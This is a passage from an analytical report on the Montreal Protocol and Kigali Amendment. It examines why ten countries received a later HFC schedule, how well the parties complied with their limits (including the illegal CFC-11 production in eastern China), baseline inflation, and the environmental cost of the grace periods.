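The Gulf countries are hot, but heat does not determine which countries got the later schedule. At Kigali the parties defined a hot country as one whose peak monthly temperature exceeds 35°C for at least two months a year, averaged over ten years. As Carvalho and colleagues point out, India does not meet this definition, though parts of the country do get that hot. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025* shows that Mauritania and the Central African Republic are on the list of hot countries but are in Group 1, which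 has the earlier schedule.

The parties dealt with heat separately, through a renewable exemption for certain air conditioners in hot countries, which is open to countries in either group. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration, no country had made full use of it by the end of 2025. There was more uncertainty in 2016, and Ghosh and Chaturvedi say India wanted to test the substitutes in its own climate before committing itself. That could justify waiting until the tests were done, but it hardly justifies a fixed schedule that runs to 2047.

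### Learning from others

India argued that the baseline for developing countries should depend on when developed countries had cut their use to 30 per cent, because by then manufacturers would have improved the new equipment and be making it in large numbers. In the final text, developed countries reach 30 per cent in 2029, three years before India's first cut.

Every developing country could have made this argument, but the saving depends on others going first. The later schedule gave Group 2 a second set of countries to learn from, since Group 1 makes its first cut in 2029, before Group 2, and includes China, which makes most of the world's cooling equipment. Yang describes India's approach after Kigali as waiting to see how China's chosen technology performed. Waiting is sensible for India, but it works only because China did not get the same later schedule.

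### Was China too developed?

Indian researchers had argued for years that China should no longer count as an ordinary developing country. According to a 2014 IHS Chemicals study quoted by Down To Earth, annual HFC use per person was about 470 grams in developed countries, 117 in China and 17 in India, with an average of 40 for developing countries. Down To Earth also objected that the Multilateral Fund had paid for much of China's factory capacity, and that China was using it to supply developed countries.

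These numbers are a fair reason to treat China and India differently, but they don't justify the group of ten that got the later schedule. Qatar, Kuwait and the UAE are far richer per person than China, and the UAE has never drawn on the Multilateral Fund. Many African countries that are poorer than India and use less HFC accepted the earlier dates.

The ten countries were self-selected, and neither heat, poverty nor patents distinguishes them from other countries. Eight of them had asked for a freeze in 2028 or later, India and Iran separately and the six Gulf states as a group. Pakistan had asked for an earlier freeze but had little reason to refuse a later date. The Shakti Foundation lists no proposal from Iraq. The parties accepted the list because they wanted a consensus and because the countries on it used a small share of the world's HFCs at the time.

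### Two more years?

The deferral clause agreed at Kigali lets the parties move Group 2's freeze from 2028 to 2030, after a review by the technical panel, if the group's use of HFCs grows by more than a certain amount.

How much a country gains from deferring the freeze depends on how fast its use grows. Suppose Ostrana is in Group 2, with the baseline of 13.9 million tonnes from the earlier example, and uses 11 million tonnes in 2026. If its use grows by 10 per cent a year, it will reach 13.3 million tonnes in 2028, which is within the limit, and 14.6 million in 2029. Deferring the freeze would then allow only 0.7 million tonnes more over the two years, compared with 7 million at 20 per cent growth. Without the HCFC share, the baseline would be 10 million tonnes, and the deferral would allow 8 million more even at the slower rate. India's growth may be at the fast end. Its reported consumption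 rose by 37 per cent, from 41.8 million to 57.2 million tonnes, between the two years on record as of March 2024.

Carvalho and colleagues presented the panel's review in July 2024. They compared the substitutes available to the two groups of developing countries on criteria such as price, safety, ease of repair and commercial availability, and found no difference between Group 1 and Group 2 on most of them. Many countries in both groups were already using substitutes. Most Group 2 countries, for example, widely used isobutane in household refrigerators, and R-32 was becoming more common in their air conditioners.

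The one difference it found was that manufacturers or buyers in Group 2 might resist some refrigerants that work well in developed countries, for reasons including missing safety tests, a shortage of spare parts and too few trained technicians. A two-year delay would not necessarily fix any of these problems, and several also apply to Group 1 countries.

The panel did not recommend for or against a deferral. It did not assess whether the ten countries could meet their limits, and it left any change in the schedule to the parties. The facts it reported gave little support for a deferral, however, and the parties did not grant one.

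### Who has joined

The amendment took effect on 1 January 2019, but by 19 April 2024 only two of the ten countries in Group 2, India and the UAE, had ratified it. Bahrain followed on 1 July 2024. Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were among nine countries that joined in 2025, which brought the total to 171. The Ozone Secretariat counted 173 ratifications among the 198 parties in July 2026, and the total was 176 by that November. Iran, Iraq and Qatar had still not joined.

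The later schedule seems to have secured these countries' consent at Kigali without making them hurry to ratify. A Group 2 country has no HFC limit before 2028 whether it joins or not, so it has little reason to hurry. The same thing happened after 1987 for the same reason. Trade measures pressed small importers to join the original Protocol, but they cannot yet do so here because the ban on trading HFCs with non-parties starts only after the Group 2 freeze. Funding has not created much pressure to ratify either, since the Multilateral Fund's plans for 2024–2026 already included work in Iran, Iraq, Oman, Pakistan and Qatar when none of the five had ratified.

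The Secretariat will set the Group 2 baselines from 2027, once those countries have reported their figures for all three years. Their freeze will fall within the Fund's next budget period. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* reported that the technical panel had estimated the needs of all developing countries for 2027–2029 at between US$1.23 billion and US$1.69 billion. In November 2026 the parties agreed on US$695 million, little more than half of the lower figure and well below the record US$965 million for the previous three years. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reported that campaigners were asking donors to match that record.

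## Did countries meet their obligations when the extra time ran out?

By their own governments' figures, most developing countries stayed within their limits, and those that went over usually came back under within a few years. But the largest known evasion, the illegal production of CFC-11 in China after 2012, came to light because scientists measured the gas in the air.

### How the parties deal with a breach

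Every party must send the Ozone Secretariat its production, import and export figures for the year by the following 30 September. The Secretariat calculates each country's consumption, compares it with the limit and asks any government that exceeded it to explain. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the case goes to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten governments, which recommends what to do. Only the full meeting of the parties can declare a breach. A government can also report itself or another party.

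The committee tries to get countries back within their limits rather than assign blame. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, traces this to the negotiations. The United States proposed an elaborate procedure late in the 1987 talks, but some Europeans saw it as a tactic to clutter the agenda, and the treaty left the details for later. Norway and others found the interim version of 1990 too weak, but some governments that doubted they could meet their limits were reluctant to accept a stronger one.

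Under the final version, the parties can offer help with money, technology or record-keeping, issue a caution, or suspend some of a country's rights under the treaty, including the right to trade. They nearly always begin with help and ask for a plan of action, in which the government sets yearly targets for getting back to its limit. A country that keeps to its plan faces no further measures, even if it still consumes more than the treaty allows, so the plan gives it a short extra grace period.

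By the end of 1995 the committee had asked 16 parties to explain why they kept failing to report data. Four did not cooperate, and half of those it questioned brought some data to the meeting or sent it just before. The parties had threatened only one country, Mauritania, with the loss of its Multilateral Fund money, and it responded almost at once. Victor concludes that money from the Fund did more than the committee to get developing countries to report.

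### The CFC deadlines

The first test was the freeze of July 1999. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/16*, the parties presumed that 15 developing countries, including Bangladesh, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, had broken it. All 15 had reported exceeding their baselines in 1999 or 2000, and none had answered a request for figures covering the exact twelve months of the freeze. The parties let them keep receiving aid as long as they were working towards their limits, but warned that other countries might stop selling them CFCs.

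The 15 were a small share of the more than 110 countries that had received money from the Fund, though the parties dealt with some others separately, including Cameroon. Its baseline was 256.9 tonnes, weighted by ozone-depleting potential. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/23* records that Cameroon reported consumption of 362 tonnes, 41 per cent more than allowed, although the Fund had approved US$5.6 million for it since 1993.

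The group was down to four countries for the freeze's second year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/17*: Guatemala, Malta, Pakistan and Papua New Guinea. The drop from 15 overstates the improvement, because the parties had moved some cases, such as Ethiopia's, into separate decisions. Only Papua New Guinea was in both groups.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Non-Compliance by Groups of Parties* shows that the parties issued similar group decisions on CFCs, halons and methyl bromide for 2002 and on methyl chloroform for 2003, each time asking for plans of action. They then handled breaches country by country, so no single decision gives the number of countries that missed the 50 per cent cut in CFCs in 2005 or the 85 per cent cut in 2007. The best-known breach was Bangladesh's, which exceeded its limit in the last years before the phase-out because its drug companies still used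 CFCs in asthma inhalers. In 2010 the parties allowed several countries, including Bangladesh, China and India, to keep using CFCs for inhalers for a time after the general phase-out.

China and India, the two largest CFC producers among developing countries, stopped production early, apart from small amounts for inhalers. China closed its plants in July 2007 and India in August 2008, and the Fund paid both to do so.

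### A grace period that the parties shortened

In September 2007 the parties to the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries less time to give up HCFCs, moving the freeze from 2016 to 2013 and the near-complete phase-out from 2040 to 2030.

Developed countries gave up much less. Their old schedule already required a 99.5 per cent cut by 2020, so the main change for them was that the 2010 cut rose from 65 to 75 per cent. The gap between the two groups' near-complete phase-outs shrank from twenty years to ten.

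Developing countries accepted the faster schedule largely because donors agreed to pay. The Fund had helped many companies switch from CFCs to HCFCs on the understanding that it would not pay for a second conversion. In 2007 the parties promised "stable and sufficient" funding for the schedule's agreed extra costs, and the Fund later agreed to pay for some second conversions. It covered only factory capacity installed by 21 September 2007, the date of the agreement, so a company could not build a new HCFC line after that and then claim for replacing it. In 2013 the Fund agreed to pay China up to US$385 million to close its HCFC production by 2030.

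Delay had also become less attractive to both sides. HCFC factories had grown far faster than the Protocol's experts forecast, as Kaniaru and colleagues had warned, so each extra year left more to convert. Developed countries also wanted the climate benefit. Earlier in 2007, a study by Guus Velders and colleagues had estimated that the Protocol was cutting greenhouse gases by several times as much as the first round of Kyoto targets would. The new dates bound every party without new ratifications.

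Developing countries then did better than the new schedule required. Their limit fell to 90 per cent of the baseline in 2015, 65 per cent in 2020 and 32.5 per cent in 2025. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) puts their total consumption before the 2025 cut at 35.9 per cent of the baseline, little more than half the limit then in force. The Fund's staff expected them to meet the 2025 limit as well. Across all the Protocol's gases, the Ozone Secretariat counted only five parties in declared breach of a production or consumption limit in the ten years to October 2024.

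North Korea was the main exception. It had a plan of action to get back within its HCFC limits by 2023, but exceeded the plan's targets in 2021 and 2023 and the treaty's limit in 2024. After years of cautions, the parties suspended its trade in HCFCs in November 2025, the first time they had suspended a country's rights under the treaty. The suspension probably has little effect, since North Korea makes HCFCs itself and no party had reported selling it any after 2021. The government replied that its plan had depended on aid, which UN sanctions had stopped. In July 2026 the committee asked the Secretariat to find out what help the UN sanctions would allow, and to consider an online workshop for North Korean officials.

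### The 2024 freeze on HFCs

Countries in Kigali Group 1 had to freeze their HFC consumption in 2024. In December 2025 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA 2025), a campaign group, counted 14 countries above their baselines out of 122 with enough data, though some of the figures were for 2023, before the freeze began. In November 2025 the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025) noted possible breaches by 16 parties, but some of those parties were outside Article 5 and some of the possible breaches involved other gases.

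By July 2026 most of the cases had been resolved, often because data or baselines had been revised. Six of the countries, including Sri Lanka and Uganda, had corrected their data. Zambia, which the parties had declared in breach, found that it had counted refrigerant mixtures and their ingredients separately. Bosnia and Herzegovina and Morocco had obtained revised baselines, and Mali was asking for one. Saint Lucia had a deferral because the pandemic had distorted its baseline years.

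Saint Vincent and the Grenadines committed the clearest real breach, consuming the equivalent of 45,975 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 against a limit of 25,280. In January 2025 it cut its import quota to about a third of 2024 consumption, which brought it within the limit that year but left repair workers short of gas. In November 2025 the parties rejected its first plan of action, which would have given it until 2035 to return to its limit. The government then raised the quota for 2026 and promised to return to its limit in 2027, and the committee accepted this plan.

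Changes to baselines matter far more than breaches of this size. In July 2025 the committee backed Nigeria's request to revise its HFC figures for 2020–2022, which raised the average from 9.5 million tonnes a year to 19.3 million. The extra 9.8 million tonnes is more than 400 times Saint Vincent's excess. Nigeria had a reasonable case, because its customs service had no separate codes for HFCs in those years and the country produced importers' invoices for the full amount. The committee does turn down weak requests, and by October 2024 it had approved only two of twelve HFC requests. In July 2025 it asked Armenia for more evidence, because the single new invoice covered 33 of the 249 tonnes the country wanted to add for one year. That request was still on the committee's agenda a year later.

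Article 5 parties' HFC consumption peaked in 2022 and then fell, before any limit applied to them. The Ozone Secretariat calls this a significant achievement. But 2022 was the last baseline year for Group 1, so part of the fall may have happened because countries stopped buying heavily to secure a larger allowance.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

By 2010 governments reported almost no CFC production. CFC-11 has no natural source, but it leaks for decades from old insulating foam and equipment, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly.

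Scientists can estimate emissions of CFC-11 from the amount in the air. The atmosphere held a little over 5 million tonnes at the time, and ultraviolet light in the stratosphere destroyed about 2 per cent of it, or roughly 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the total fell by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, sources on the ground must have released the other 50,000. The concentration fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast.

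Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported the change in *Nature* in May 2018. Shifts in the winds that carry the gas up to the stratosphere could explain part of it, so they compared the two hemispheres. The northern hemisphere's excess of CFC-11 had grown, and because air takes about a year to mix across the equator, this pointed to new releases in the north. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent. Measurements in Hawaii suggested the gas came from eastern Asia.

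A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China, using stations on the islands of Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Readings there jump when the wind blows from a polluting area, which weather models can help locate. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from regions that no station covered well enough.

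In 2018, eighteen Chinese foam manufacturers in ten provinces told campaigners at EIA that they used CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Most of the gas stays in the foam at first, so production must have been several times larger than the extra emissions. The Protocol's technical panel estimated production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year.

China's government inspected foam and chemical companies and prosecuted some of them. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to their pre-2013 level, but the foam made in those years will keep leaking.

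The illegal production had lasted about six years without showing up in the data that governments reported. The Secretariat can check whether a country's figures are complete and whether they match those of its trading partners, but a factory that sells unrecorded gas within its own country leaves nothing to compare. The parties did not declare China in breach. EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* (2025) says that the case exposed major gaps in monitoring, reporting and verification. The committee also has no independent way to check whether a country's licensing system works.

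The air measurements support the rest of the record. Until 2012, the concentration of CFC-11 fell much as the reported phase-out implied. The unexplained rise in emissions was less than a twentieth of their peak of about 350,000 tonnes a year.

The parties have been slow to close the gaps. EIA traces their discussions of stronger institutions back to a 2019 Secretariat paper on illegal production and trade. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties again failed to agree on stronger institutions in November 2026, and could not settle the terms for new air monitoring stations, which would mostly be in the global South. They were also still trying to explain why the air contains more HFC-23 than reported emissions would produce. The limits do not cover controlled substances made as raw material for other chemicals, which leaves opportunities for evasion. Factories made 2.16 million tonnes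 of these substances for that purpose in 2024.

### Time, money, prices and supply

All developing countries under Article 5 got the delay, and nearly all could get money, so few comparisons between them are possible. The best evidence comes from countries that lacked the delay, the money, or both.

| Countries | Extra time in the treaty | Outside money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Article 5 parties, CFCs | Yes | Yes | Most met the freeze of 1999 |
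| Cameroon, CFCs | Yes | Yes | Over its baseline at the freeze |
| Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Poland and Bulgaria, CFCs | No | Not before the deadline | Told the parties in 1995 that they would miss it |
| North Korea, HCFCs | Yes | Stopped by UN sanctions | Over its limit |

The five former communist countries did not count as developing countries, so they had to stop using CFCs in 1996 and could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. According to Victor, another fund, the Global Environment Facility, offered to pay, provided that the committee first approved each country's plan. Russia closed its CFC plants at the end of 2000, almost five years late, so in effect it received both a grace period and funding. These countries are a poor match for developing countries because their economies collapsed in the 1990s, but their experience suggests that the 1996 deadline would also have been too early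 for many Article 5 parties.

North Korea's case suggests that extra time is not enough without money, though the country's isolation would make any transition hard. Cameroon had both extra time and money and still missed the first deadline.

The delay helped mainly by giving the Fund time to work. The Fund did not exist when developed countries froze their own use in 1989. UNEP's *Ten years of the Protocol* (1997) reported that the Fund's projects had already phased out about 20,000 tonnes a year, well ahead of target. According to edie, when developing countries' freeze began in July 1999, the Fund had paid out about US$900 million for projects meant to end more than half of their consumption. The Fund received its largest budget up to then before the 2005 cut. edie's *USD573 million to half CFCs in developing world* reported that the Fund's projects in 125 countries would eliminate a total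 of 226,000 tonnes.

CFC suppliers left the market partly because developed countries' allowance for making CFCs for developing countries shrank in step with developing countries' own limits, and partly because the Fund paid producers in countries such as Argentina, China and India to close. A small importing country could then comply without policing every repair shop, because no legal supplier was left. This mattered most in 2007 and 2010. It cannot explain compliance before 2007, since CFCs were still plentiful and cheap in 2005.

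Falling prices of substitutes probably helped the CFC phase-out less than supporters of the delay had hoped. Chinese foam makers still went back to CFC-11 after the phase-out because it was cheaper. The 2013 freeze on HCFCs may have added to the temptation to cheat by limiting supplies of the legal gas that many of them used instead.

Prices and export markets seem to matter more for HFCs. By mid-2026 the Fund had approved US$172 million for the first stage of HFC plans in 91 countries, an average of less than US$2 million each. Most of this was approved too late to explain a fall in consumption that began in 2023. By then, Chinese makers of room air conditioners had mostly switched to R-32, which is cheaper and uses about a third as much of the country's allowance per tonne as the mixture it replaced.

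## What did the waiting cost the environment?

A grace period can let a country release more gas while still meeting all its limits. The country may use as much as it likes until the freeze, and if its baseline years are still to come, heavy use in those years also raises every later limit.

### Why a future baseline rewards extra use

Baseline inflation means raising output or use during the baseline years, which enlarges the later allowance. Suppose Ostrana is in Kigali Group 1 and consumes one more tonne of an HFC in 2021 than it needs. Its baseline is a three-year average, so it rises by a third of a tonne, and so does its limit for each year from 2024 to 2028. The limits then fall in steps to 20 per cent of the baseline. The extra tonne allows Ostrana a total of about 5.5 more tonnes by the end of 2044, and 0.07 tonnes a year after that. Under the Group 2 schedule, the gain is nearly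 the same, at 5.3 tonnes by the end of 2046. Developed countries could not do this, because their baseline years, 2011 to 2013, ended before the parties met at Kigali.

A bigger allowance is valuable only if the limits will bind. If Ostrana expects cheap substitutes to replace HFCs by 2030, it has little reason to want one. Companies may have a stronger motive than their governments, because a government often divides the national limit among producers according to their past output. A company that produced more in the baseline years can then make a larger share of a scarce product, leaving less for its rivals.

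Countries face a similar temptation when they expect to negotiate limits later. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) models two regions over two periods. In the first period, each region chooses its own policy, such as how much clean equipment to install, and a lax policy makes later cuts more expensive. In the second, they bargain over emissions, and one can pay the other. If the talks fail, each region chooses its own emissions.

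How much a region gets from a bargain depends on what would happen without one. A region with a lot of bargaining power gains by making the other region worse off if talks fail. If it has built many dirty plants, it will pollute heavily without a deal, and the other region will pay more to prevent that. A region with little bargaining power will end up with not much more than it would have had without a deal, so it prepares for there being none and installs less clean equipment. If each extra tonne of pollution does more harm than the last, a region that has committed itself to polluting also pushes the other to cut back.

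All these effects make emissions after the agreement higher than if the regions had agreed at the start. Beccherle and Tirole show that emissions can even end up higher than if the regions had never negotiated, though this is not the usual result. In their example of clean equipment, the regions invest as much as they would have without talks, and the late agreement still reduces pollution.

The Kigali schedules leave less to bargain over, because the parties have already fixed the percentages. The deferral clause is closer to the model, because fast growth in Group 2's use could itself lead to a concession. But the clause depends on the growth of the whole group, so a small country could do little to trigger it.

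### CFC output before the Protocol

World output of the two main CFCs fell by 3.5 per cent a year between 1974 and 1982, after scientists had warned about the ozone layer. It then grew by about 6 per cent a year from 1983 to 1987, while governments were negotiating. The 1987 treaty measured cuts from 1986 output, so producers who expected a treaty had a reason to make more.

Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003) tried to measure how much of the growth in CFC production was strategic in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*. They treated the United States and the other reporting producers, mainly in Europe and Japan, as two players. Using annual data from 1958 to 1987, they estimated how much each raised its output when the other produced one more tonne, controlling for national income and the price of oil.

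| Years | Extra US output per extra tonne made elsewhere | Extra output elsewhere per extra US tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1974 | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| 1975–1982 | 0.61 | 1.69 |
| 1983–1987 | 0.58 | 1.78 |

They concluded that American producers had become less aggressive and the other producers more aggressive, which on balance added about 200,000 tons of CFCs in the last few years before the treaty. That is roughly 1 per cent of all the CFCs ever made.

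This is weak evidence of baseline inflation. About seven-eighths of the change in each column had happened by 1975–1982, before governments were negotiating any limits. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Auffhammer and colleagues suggest that foreign producers moved into the market that American companies had left. Oddly, the estimates for the last period also imply that one extra American tonne leads to 1.78 tonnes elsewhere, which leads to another 1.03 American tonnes, and so on without end. The estimates probably reflect rising demand in all these countries as well as producers' reactions to one another.

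Producers in the 1980s also had to guess which year would count as the baseline. After the Kigali Amendment, producers knew the baseline years, and those in developing countries had more than three years' notice before the first one began.

### The race for Chinese quotas

The best evidence of intent comes from China. CCR, a Chinese chemical industry magazine, reported that some producers had hurried to finish HFC plants before the baseline years began in 2020, to compete for larger quotas. They had seen prices rise when the government introduced quotas for HCFCs. In 2019 alone, producers added capacity for 80,000 tonnes a year of HFC-32 (the refrigerant R-32), 60,000 of HFC-125 and 30,000 of HFC-134a. At full output, these additions come to about 307 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, about a third of China's later consumption limit.

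Demand does not seem to explain all of this expansion. Car production, which drives demand for HFC-134a, fell for much of 2019, and exports of HFC-125 dropped sharply that year. But new capacity raises a baseline only if the plants run. Exports also do not count as consumption, so a company that sold its extra gas abroad would have raised China's production baseline but not its consumption baseline.

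Baseline inflation should make a country's use rise in the baseline years and fall straight afterwards. The 2022 peak in Article 5 parties' consumption fits this pattern, but other causes could have produced it too:

- Demand for cooling was growing, and in 2020 the HCFC limit fell from 90 to 65 per cent of the baseline, so companies needed more HFCs during exactly these years.
- Chinese makers of air conditioners were moving to R-32, which lowers consumption in carbon dioxide equivalent even if sales do not fall.
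- The pandemic reduced purchases in some countries in 2020 and 2021, and some of that demand may have moved into 2022. This would have lowered the average on which the baseline depends, or left it unchanged.

Companies can also cut their use of a gas before a limit takes effect. In *Projections of hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) emissions and the resulting global warming*, Velders, Daniel and colleagues (2022) estimated from measurements of the air that HFC emissions in 2017–2019 were about 20 per cent lower than earlier forecasts. This was mainly because industrial and commercial refrigeration used less HFC-143a, which has a particularly strong warming effect. The researchers suggest that companies may have been preparing for national or global rules.

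### Surplus allowances

In 2023 China consumed HFCs equivalent to 769.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which was 85 per cent of its limit, according to EIA's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth*. China could therefore increase its consumption by about 18 per cent, to about 905 million tonnes, without exceeding the limit. Even after the limit falls by 10 per cent in 2029, China could consume 45 million tonnes more than it did in 2023. The limit will not fall below China's 2023 consumption until 2035. EIA argues that the baseline formula leaves too much room for growth.

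The surplus could exist even if no one inflated the baseline, because the formula also adds a share of the country's HCFC baseline. In the earlier example, that share raised Ostrana's limit from 10 million tonnes to 13.9 million, so if its use never changed, it would be at 72 per cent of its limit. The HCFC share probably makes up more than 15 per cent of China's limit, since China was the largest user of HCFCs in the developing world. If so, China used more HFCs in 2023 than its average for 2020–2022, and most of the surplus came from the terms agreed at Kigali, not from the race for quotas.

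Some of China's domestic limits already restrict supply. The government sets a separate production quota for each gas, and CHEAA, the Chinese appliance makers' association, reported that prices of HFC-32 and other HFCs rose steadily in 2024 and 2025. The government then raised the total production quota for 2026 by 5,963 tonnes, to 797,845 tonnes, partly to ease the shortage. The increase is less than 1 per cent, but it shows how a surplus can do harm, because a tighter national limit might have kept prices high enough to push manufacturers towards propane.

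The 14 countries that EIA found above their baselines had no surplus, and the small importers among them had few ways to inflate one.

A country's reported baseline can also grow after the baseline years are over. Nigeria's revised figures doubled its average for 2020–2022, and developed countries had to estimate some of their past use. Ravindran and Aggarwal (2021), in *Kigali Amendment*, criticised the United States for proposing a production baseline of 375 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 157 million more than it reported producing in 2019. The difference does not show how far the baseline was inflated, because American production may have fallen after 2013 and the baseline includes a share of past HCFCs. If the whole difference were inflation, it would add about 24 million tonnes a year to the 15 per cent of its baseline that the country may keep indefinitely.

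### Group 2's baseline years

The ten countries with the later schedule (Group 2) are in their baseline years until 31 December 2026. The full evidence will not exist until they report their 2026 figures in late 2027, but it should allow a better test than the Group 1 data. If baseline inflation is common, use in Group 2 should rise unusually fast in 2024–2026 and level off in 2027. Group 1's use should show no such pattern in those years, because its baselines are already fixed.

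Fast growth in India's HFC consumption would not be enough to prove that it inflated its baseline. Consumption was already rising quickly before the baseline period, when extra use would not have raised India's later limits. Demand for cooling is also likely to more than double by 2035 under current policies, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). Air conditioners bought before India's first cut in 2032 may run well into the 2030s, and technicians will need refrigerant to service them.

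In April 2026 India's environment ministry told officials to stop approving new HFC production after 31 December 2027, Ghanekar reported in *No new clearances for production of refrigerant gases after 2027*. Companies that apply before then must guarantee that their plants will be producing by that date. A plant that opens in 2027 will be too late to raise India's baseline and too new to qualify for conversion money from the Multilateral Fund, but it will still compete for a share of the frozen total. The parties' 1995 ban on new CFC capacity came much earlier in the process, near the start of the developing countries' baseline period.

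Oman asked the Multilateral Fund to support a plan to stop its HFC use from growing before the 2028 freeze, which would keep its baseline low and leave it with a smaller allowance afterwards. By July 2026 the Fund's Executive Committee had postponed the request twice, according to EIA (2026). One of the technical panel's spending scenarios for 2027–2029 included no money for HFC plans in Group 2. A government that wants to act early may therefore have to wait until its use has grown.

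### What the later schedule adds

During the Kigali talks, the Centre for Science and Environment's *Is quibbling over the 2020-22/ 2024-26 baseline for A5 parties worthwhile* (2016) used the technical panel's data to compare the two baselines on offer. In each scenario, developing countries freeze three years after their baseline period ends and cut to 15 per cent of the baseline 16 years later. The scenarios differ only in which countries get the later baseline.

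| Scenario | Emissions avoided (billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) |
|---|---|
| All developing countries use 2020–2022 | 64 |
| China uses 2020–2022, the rest use 2024–2026 | 59 |
| All developing countries use 2024–2026 | 51 |

The Centre called the 5-billion-tonne difference between the first two scenarios insignificant because it averages about 140 million tonnes a year over 35 years. It wanted developed countries to stop pressing India and others to accept the earlier years. The total is about as much carbon dioxide as the United States emits in a year, so whether it is insignificant depends on the comparison.

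The middle result follows almost directly from the Centre's assumption that China accounts for 60 per cent of developing countries' use. Moving all developing countries to the later baseline adds 13 billion tonnes, and the 40 per cent of use outside China accounts for 5.2 billion of that. On the same reasoning, each tenth of developing countries' use that moves to the later baseline adds about 1.3 billion tonnes. Only ten countries finally got the later baseline, far fewer than all the developing countries other than China. If those ten account for 20 per cent of developing countries' use, the later schedule adds about 2.6 billion tonnes. At 30 per cent, it adds about 3.9 billion.

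These figures are rough, because the final schedules differ from the Centre's scenarios and because the later baseline does more harm when use grows faster. If a country's HFC use grew by 8 per cent a year until its freeze, it could lawfully use about 64 per cent more between 2024 and 2046 under the Group 2 schedule than under the Group 1 schedule, excluding the HCFC share of the baselines. Group 2's final limit is 15 per cent of its baseline, compared with 20 per cent for Group 1, but it allows less HFC use only if use grows by less than about 7.5 per cent a year between the two baseline periods.

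Velders and colleagues estimate the warming effect of the whole amendment, but not of the later schedules separately. If every country complies, they expect HFCs to contribute about 0.04°C to warming in 2100, and Group 2's extra allowance can account for only part of that. As a rule of thumb, a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so 5 billion tonnes would add about 0.002°C. Both figures understate the delay's effect on mid-century temperatures. Most HFCs break down within years or decades, so much of the warming from gas released in the 2030s will have faded by 2100.

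### Factories and smugglers

With CFCs, developed countries worried more about leakage, in which a restricted activity moves to places where the restriction does not yet apply. Between 1996 and 2010, companies in developing countries could legally make these gases, even though their legal use had almost ended elsewhere.

CFC production grew in developing countries, but by much less than negotiators had feared. In 1995–1997 China made about 47,000 tonnes a year and India about 23,000, which became the baselines when the Multilateral Fund later paid them to end production. Together they made about a ninth of what the ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per head would have allowed them to consume, and only about 6 per cent of what the world used in 1986. Even if every tonne had replaced output lost in developed countries, more than nine-tenths of the reduction would have remained. The forecast that four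 large developing countries could double the 1986 baseline reflected what the rules permitted before there was a fund or a ban on new plants.

The original fear came closer to being realized with HCFCs, because capacity in developing countries had grown far beyond the experts' forecast by the time the parties shortened the grace period.

Different deadlines also made smuggling profitable, because a gas that was cheap and legal in one country was banned or heavily taxed in another. The United States began taxing new CFCs in 1990 at $1.37 a pound, about twice the price of the gas, according to ILSR's *CFC Phaseout*. By 1996 the tax was $4.90 a pound, so smuggling in a tonne avoided about US$10,800 in tax. Congress exempted recycled CFCs, which gave smugglers a reason to label new gas as used.

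Estimates from the mid-1990s put CFC smuggling into the United States at 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year, although nobody could count the shipments that customs officers missed. The higher figure is less than 2 per cent of world use of ozone-depleting substances in 1986. Much of the smuggled gas came from Russia, which had no grace period and was late in closing its plants, so only part of the smuggling resulted from giving developing countries more time. The CFC-11 made illegally in eastern China after 2012 did not result from the grace period, which had already ended.

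### Compared with staying outside

Whether the delay was worth the extra emissions depends on what the countries would have done otherwise. Velders and colleagues project HFC emissions in 2050 of 1.9 to 3.6 billion tonnes a year under the national policies in place at the end of 2020, and 0.9 to 1.0 billion if every country also complies with the Kigali Amendment. The amendment would therefore save at least about a billion tonnes a year by 2050, several times the average annual extra emissions that the Centre for Science and Environment calculated for the later baseline.

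A comparison for India alone gives a similar answer. In *Changing the course of the planet*, Ghosh and Chaturvedi expected India to produce 7 per cent of the world's HFC emissions in 2050 without controls. That is about 300 million tonnes a year, based on the Ozone Secretariat's projection of 4.26 billion tonnes. If the later schedule for all ten countries adds 2.6 billion tonnes in total, refusing it would avoid those emissions, but about nine years of uncontrolled Indian emissions at that level would cancel the saving.

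This calculation favors the delay because it assumes that India would otherwise have stayed out and done nothing. India had agreed to negotiate before anyone offered it a later schedule, and its exporters and appliance makers would have faced other countries' rules anyway. The parties could also have offered an earlier baseline with more money. The assumption is right only for a country that would have refused every such offer.

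The same caution applies to CFCs. *Climate action whose time is here*, in The New Indian Express, cites a calculation suggesting that the binding ozone controls could avert about 2.5°C of warming by the end of the century. The calculation compares the Protocol with no controls at all, but the delay should be credited only with the warming averted by countries that would not have joined without it.

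For some of the ten Kigali countries, the extra time achieved little. Three of them have still not ratified the amendment, and Pakistan got at least two more years of unlimited use than it had asked for.

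## Who should get more time, and when should it end?

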